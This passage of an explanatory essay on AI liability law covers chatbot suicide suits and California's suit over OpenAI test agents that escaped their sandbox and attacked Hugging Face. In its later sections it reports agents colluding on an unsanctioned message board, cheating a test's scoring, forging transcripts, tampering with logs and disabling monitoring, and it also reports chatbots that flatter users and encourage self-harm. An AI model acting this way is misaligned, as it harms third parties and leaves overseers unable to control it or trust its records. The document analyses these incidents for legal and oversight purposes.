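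Carmakers also never had a free-speech defence. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage, because the defendants had not explained why words put together by a language model express anything. The free-speech group FIRE calls her analysis cursory on its page about the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like Garcia's may give plaintiffs "false hope".

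The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and it does not bind other judges. The ruling is still useful to plaintiffs, as Selna's was, because it is one of the few detailed explanations of how such a claim could work.

### What the suits against OpenAI allege

Adam Raine's parents filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco in August 2025, after the 16-year-old had killed himself following months of conversations with ChatGPT. They claimed that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI had failed to warn of the danger. They alleged that OpenAI's own software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing had stopped the conversations. These flags resemble the evidence about McGee's 23 strikeouts in *Benavides*. OpenAI answered that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. The case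 appears to be undecided.

Many more suits have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints filed on two days in October 2026, eight of them by state attorneys general. California has gathered many of the private suits into a single proceeding, No. 5431.

The Florida Attorney General had already sued in June, on ten counts that include strict liability, negligence and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). A typical private suit, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), pleads defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence, and adds "negligent undertaking", which means taking on a protective task and doing it carelessly. One couple's suit uses a more unusual theory, that ChatGPT effectively practised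 medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They say ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter, who had epilepsy, to reduce the medicine that kept her alive.

| Claim | Evidence that could prove it |
|---|---|
| Defective design | Missing safeguards, a safer version, test conversations |
| Failure to warn | What the company knew and what it told users |
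| Negligent undertaking | A protection that the company promised and ran badly |
| Deceptive practices | Safety promises compared with internal records |
| Unlicensed medicine | The conversation itself |
| Public nuisance | A series of incidents and the company's response |

None of these claims requires explaining how the model works. The closest is the states' allegation that OpenAI's models flatter people and imitate emotion, and that the company made them do this to keep people talking. An expert can measure flattery from conversations alone. To show that OpenAI wanted the flattery, the states would need records of what the company rewarded in training, but they still wouldn't have to explain the model's weights.

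Causation is much harder to prove than in a car case. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software usually picks one partly by chance, so the same message can get different replies. An expert could therefore send the same conversation to the model 1,000 times. Suppose it gives a dangerous reply 30 times, and a safer version that the company already had does so twice. The safer version would then have avoided at least

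(30 − 2) / 30 ≈ 93%

of the dangerous replies. When a car misses a truck, a crash usually follows, but a dangerous reply does not usually lead to a death. The family must also show that the reply changed what the person did, and the person may have been unwell for months. Sewell's therapist, who didn't know about the app, blamed social media. Nor can a replay show how he would have answered a safer reply.

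### When is an answer wrong?

A throttle has one function, and drivers know when it fails. The same chatbot may write a love story, explain a tax form and comfort someone who is grieving, and a sentence that is good in one of those conversations could be terrible in another.

Sewell's last exchange with the character reads differently depending on context. He asked what would happen if he came home to her right now, and the reply urged him to do so. Someone who saw only those lines might take them for a scene from a romance, but someone who had read his earlier messages or knew his age might have been alarmed. A jury must decide whether the software should take such context into account.

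Medical advice is easier to judge, because a doctor can say whether a schedule for reducing epilepsy medicine was dangerous without knowing anything about the model. The consumer-expectation test could also work in the clearest cases, because ordinary people surely expect a chatbot not to encourage a child to die. The test is less useful for the many answers that are merely poor, since most people know that chatbots make mistakes.

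### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's ban on unfair and deceptive business practices and on the law of public nuisance, which protects rights that a whole community shares. It does not rely on product liability, which would fit badly because OpenAI was testing these agents, not selling them, and Hugging Face was a bystander. The nearest car case is the one over Uber's test car in Tempe.

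The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably and deliberately tested them without protections that it builds into its public products. It also says that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had got out, and that the company learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and says it assured the public that it watched its tests constantly. No court has ruled on any of this yet.

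Most of these allegations are about process, like the criticism of Toyota's missing peer reviews. But California has less to prove with such evidence than the Toyota plaintiffs did. Toyota denied that its software had caused any crash, so the plaintiffs had to link poor engineering to a software task that stopped running, and then link that failure to a crash on an exit ramp. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models had bypassed their controls and compromised Hugging Face's systems, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The remaining questions are whether a careful company would have run the tests this way and whether OpenAI misled people about them.

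OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

He is right that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents including a false report to the Philadelphia police. A news story cited in the complaint attributes that report to an Anthropic model. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates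 AI systems, has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

This argument is risky as a legal defence, though. The tugboat owners in *The T.J. Hooper* made a similar argument and lost, and if every lab had identified the problem, OpenAI could have foreseen it. A better defence would be that nobody yet knows how to contain such models reliably and that OpenAI took the precautions available. Bonta's lawyers would then ask why OpenAI tested the models before it could contain them. OpenAI could correctly answer that developers have to learn what a model can do before they release it, but that wouldn't explain why it took days and a call from the victim for OpenAI to notice what had happened.

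In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed an incident closer to the Toyota mystery. Boone notes that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable its monitoring. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for why they had weakened the monitoring. In the car cases, the lack of an explanation hurt the injured drivers, who had to prove what had happened. Here it may hurt the company, because a developer that admits it can't explain why its agents disable monitoring will struggle to argue later that it could not have expected them to do so again.

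The fines could be small. Xinhua gives the penalty as $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and there are two defendants. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each per defendant, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

A court might instead count every customer who received a misleading promise, which would make the total far larger. Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it operates. For a company of OpenAI's size, the changes to its operations would probably matter most.

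### What outsiders learned from the agents' records

Toyota's engine computer kept no record of software faults, but OpenAI's agents left an enormous one. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports findings from six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

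About 1,200 agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym were supposed to work separately but used an unsanctioned message board. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the company noze's summary of the report, counts more than 70,000 messages and 700 agents that took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on any of the test's tasks, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheating.

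The investigators could also use the records to test an explanation for the intrusion. Hugging Face had said it appeared to be an attempt to get the test's answers, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked. No expert in Bookout's case could have settled a comparable question about her car.

But the agents tried to tamper with logs, and 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were fake, according to noze. Faulty throttle software might corrupt a car's crash recorder by accident, but it doesn't forge entries to get a better score. A court should therefore give much more weight to logs that agents could not alter, such as network records on a separate computer. Developers who want to rely on their logs in court have a good reason to store them where agents can't change them.

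The investigation does much less to explain why the agents behaved like this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a fuller inquiry should examine whether particular training runs had rewarded the misbehaviour and whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months and would need deep access. Rerunning the incident would also be hard, because each agent was responding to hundreds of others and to outside websites that have since changed.

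The investigators depended on OpenAI for access. Their report states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. OpenAI defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July, but Wijk and colleagues looked at records from as early as 26 June. A reader commenting on the copy on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, objected to OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms" and suggested that laws should force companies to accept investigations of serious incidents, with access like the NTSB's.

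That seems right for the worst incidents. The six-day visit was still worthwhile. In under two months, it produced a more detailed account of what happened than the Toyota plaintiffs managed in years. It worked because the records existed and OpenAI chose to show them, which the company might refuse to do next time.

### A regulator without a recall

No American agency has the general power over AI systems that NHTSA has over cars. California has a law for the most advanced models, but it did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The law's loss-of-control category covers only incidents that cause death or bodily injury. By contrast, NHTSA receives crash reports under its standing order on driving systems before anyone has sued.

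State attorneys general have partly filled the gap. In August 2026, 15 of them told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Bonta issued subpoenas, but he alleges in his complaint that OpenAI responded with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If the allegations are true, Bonta had to sue to get the kind of data that NHTSA demands by letter, with a daily fine for not answering.

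A recall would often be easier than with cars. Most people use ChatGPT on OpenAI's computers, so the company can replace a model for everyone at once, as Waymo can with the software in its taxis. But the company can also retire the version that caused the harm, which creates a problem for evidence, so preservation orders need to cover the model as well as the messages. A recall is practically impossible for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't reach the copies.

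### Can a company's own promises become the standard?

No published standard covers how to contain an AI agent in as much detail as MISRA C covers how to write a switch statement. The closest substitutes are the companies' own safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities a developer will test for and the protections it will use. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A developer may also write a safety case for a particular model.

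If an AI company violates its own framework, plaintiffs could use that much as they used Toyota's violations of its coding rules. Bonta's claim that OpenAI ignored its internal policies is an early attempt to do this. American courts often admit a company's own rules as evidence of what it thought was careful, but they generally don't treat breaking those rules as negligence in itself, partly because that would punish companies for setting themselves high standards.

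Frameworks would be a less exact standard. NASA could count the switch statements in Toyota's program that lacked a default action, but whether a safeguard was "sufficient" is a matter of judgment. A company can also rewrite its framework before a test that would violate it. Because the frameworks deal mostly with catastrophes, such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, they would have been little help to Megan Garcia.

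If courts judge companies only by their own written policies, companies may respond by making those policies vague. One developer's policy might require staff to investigate any alert about a test agent within an hour, while a rival's promises "appropriate monitoring". If both ignore an alert for two days and have the same accident, the first has plainly broken its rule, but the second can argue that it kept its promise. The first company's lawyers would then tell it to copy the second's policy.

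Courts can avoid much of this by asking what a careful developer would have done, and by using the one-hour rule as evidence against both companies. The rule shows that someone in the industry knew about the danger and thought a quick check was affordable, so the vaguer company gains little from its vagueness. This doesn't work for deception claims, where a precise promise will always be easier to prove false. California's law requires the largest developers to write something, but it can't make them write clearly.

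If an AI developer admits a danger in its safety case, plaintiffs can use the admission against it, as they can with carmakers. But the developer would be in a worse position if it left out a known danger and its test results came out later, as they probably would in a lawsuit. Admitting known dangers therefore seems less risky, though a company that expects to settle every case may disagree.

### Developer, deployer and user

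Toyota's supplier wrote the program in the monitor chip, but Toyota sold the car and was accountable for the whole car, including that program. With AI, one company may train a model, another (the deployer) may build an app on it, and a user may then get the app to do something that neither company intended.

In Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms*, John Villasenor argues that companies should not escape liability by blaming the algorithm. California's AB 316 now largely prevents them from doing so. He would also reject most attempts to blame bad data, because makers should anticipate the data their systems will encounter. He writes that users may deserve part or all of the blame if they use a system in clearly inappropriate ways, but not if their use was foreseeable.

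Conway's order shows how a court might treat the company that supplies the model. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product and that made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Character.AI's model began at Google and that the app could not have run without the technology and computing power Google supplied. Conway allowed the claim to continue. A developer that only sells access to a sound general model would have a better defence if a small company turned the model into a therapy chatbot and removed its safeguards.

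A family that wins can still collect little if the jury assigns most of the fault to a company that can't pay. Suppose a Florida jury awards $3 million in compensation and assigns 80% of the fault to a small app company and 20% to the model's developer. Under the rule that reduced what Tesla owed in Benavides, the developer owes only its 20% share, so the family gets only $600,000 if the app company is bankrupt.

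Users' crimes raise a different problem. A woman is suing OpenAI in Florida over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, which she says ChatGPT encouraged. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a California suit in which a woman alleges that OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous. The company replied that it keeps improving how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. If liability depends on what a company knew, closer monitoring of conversations will expose it to more claims, which gives it a reason to monitor less. Courts could weaken that incentive by also asking what a careful company would have noticed.

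These questions don't arise for California in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user. They will arise when a customer tells an agent to find data and the agent breaks into another company's systems to get it. The customer chose the task, the deployer decided what the agent could access, and the developer trained the agent. A court can reasonably start with whoever could most easily have prevented the break-in, which will often be the company that controlled the agent's access.

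### Bills in Congress

Two Senate bills from 2025 would divide responsibility very differently. The AI LEAD Act, sponsored by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would define AI systems as products, which would settle the question that Garcia's case left open. It would let injured people sue developers under federal law for defective design or failure to warn. Deployers would also be liable in some cases, for example if they substantially modified a system.

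Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from many claims when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their system to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish technical information about the model. This protection makes sense if the professional can check the answer, but much less sense if no professional could detect the error.

Congress also considered a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. Goldman thought its effect on suits like Garcia's would depend on the final wording, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Neither the AI LEAD Act nor the RISE Act appears to have become law, and both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.
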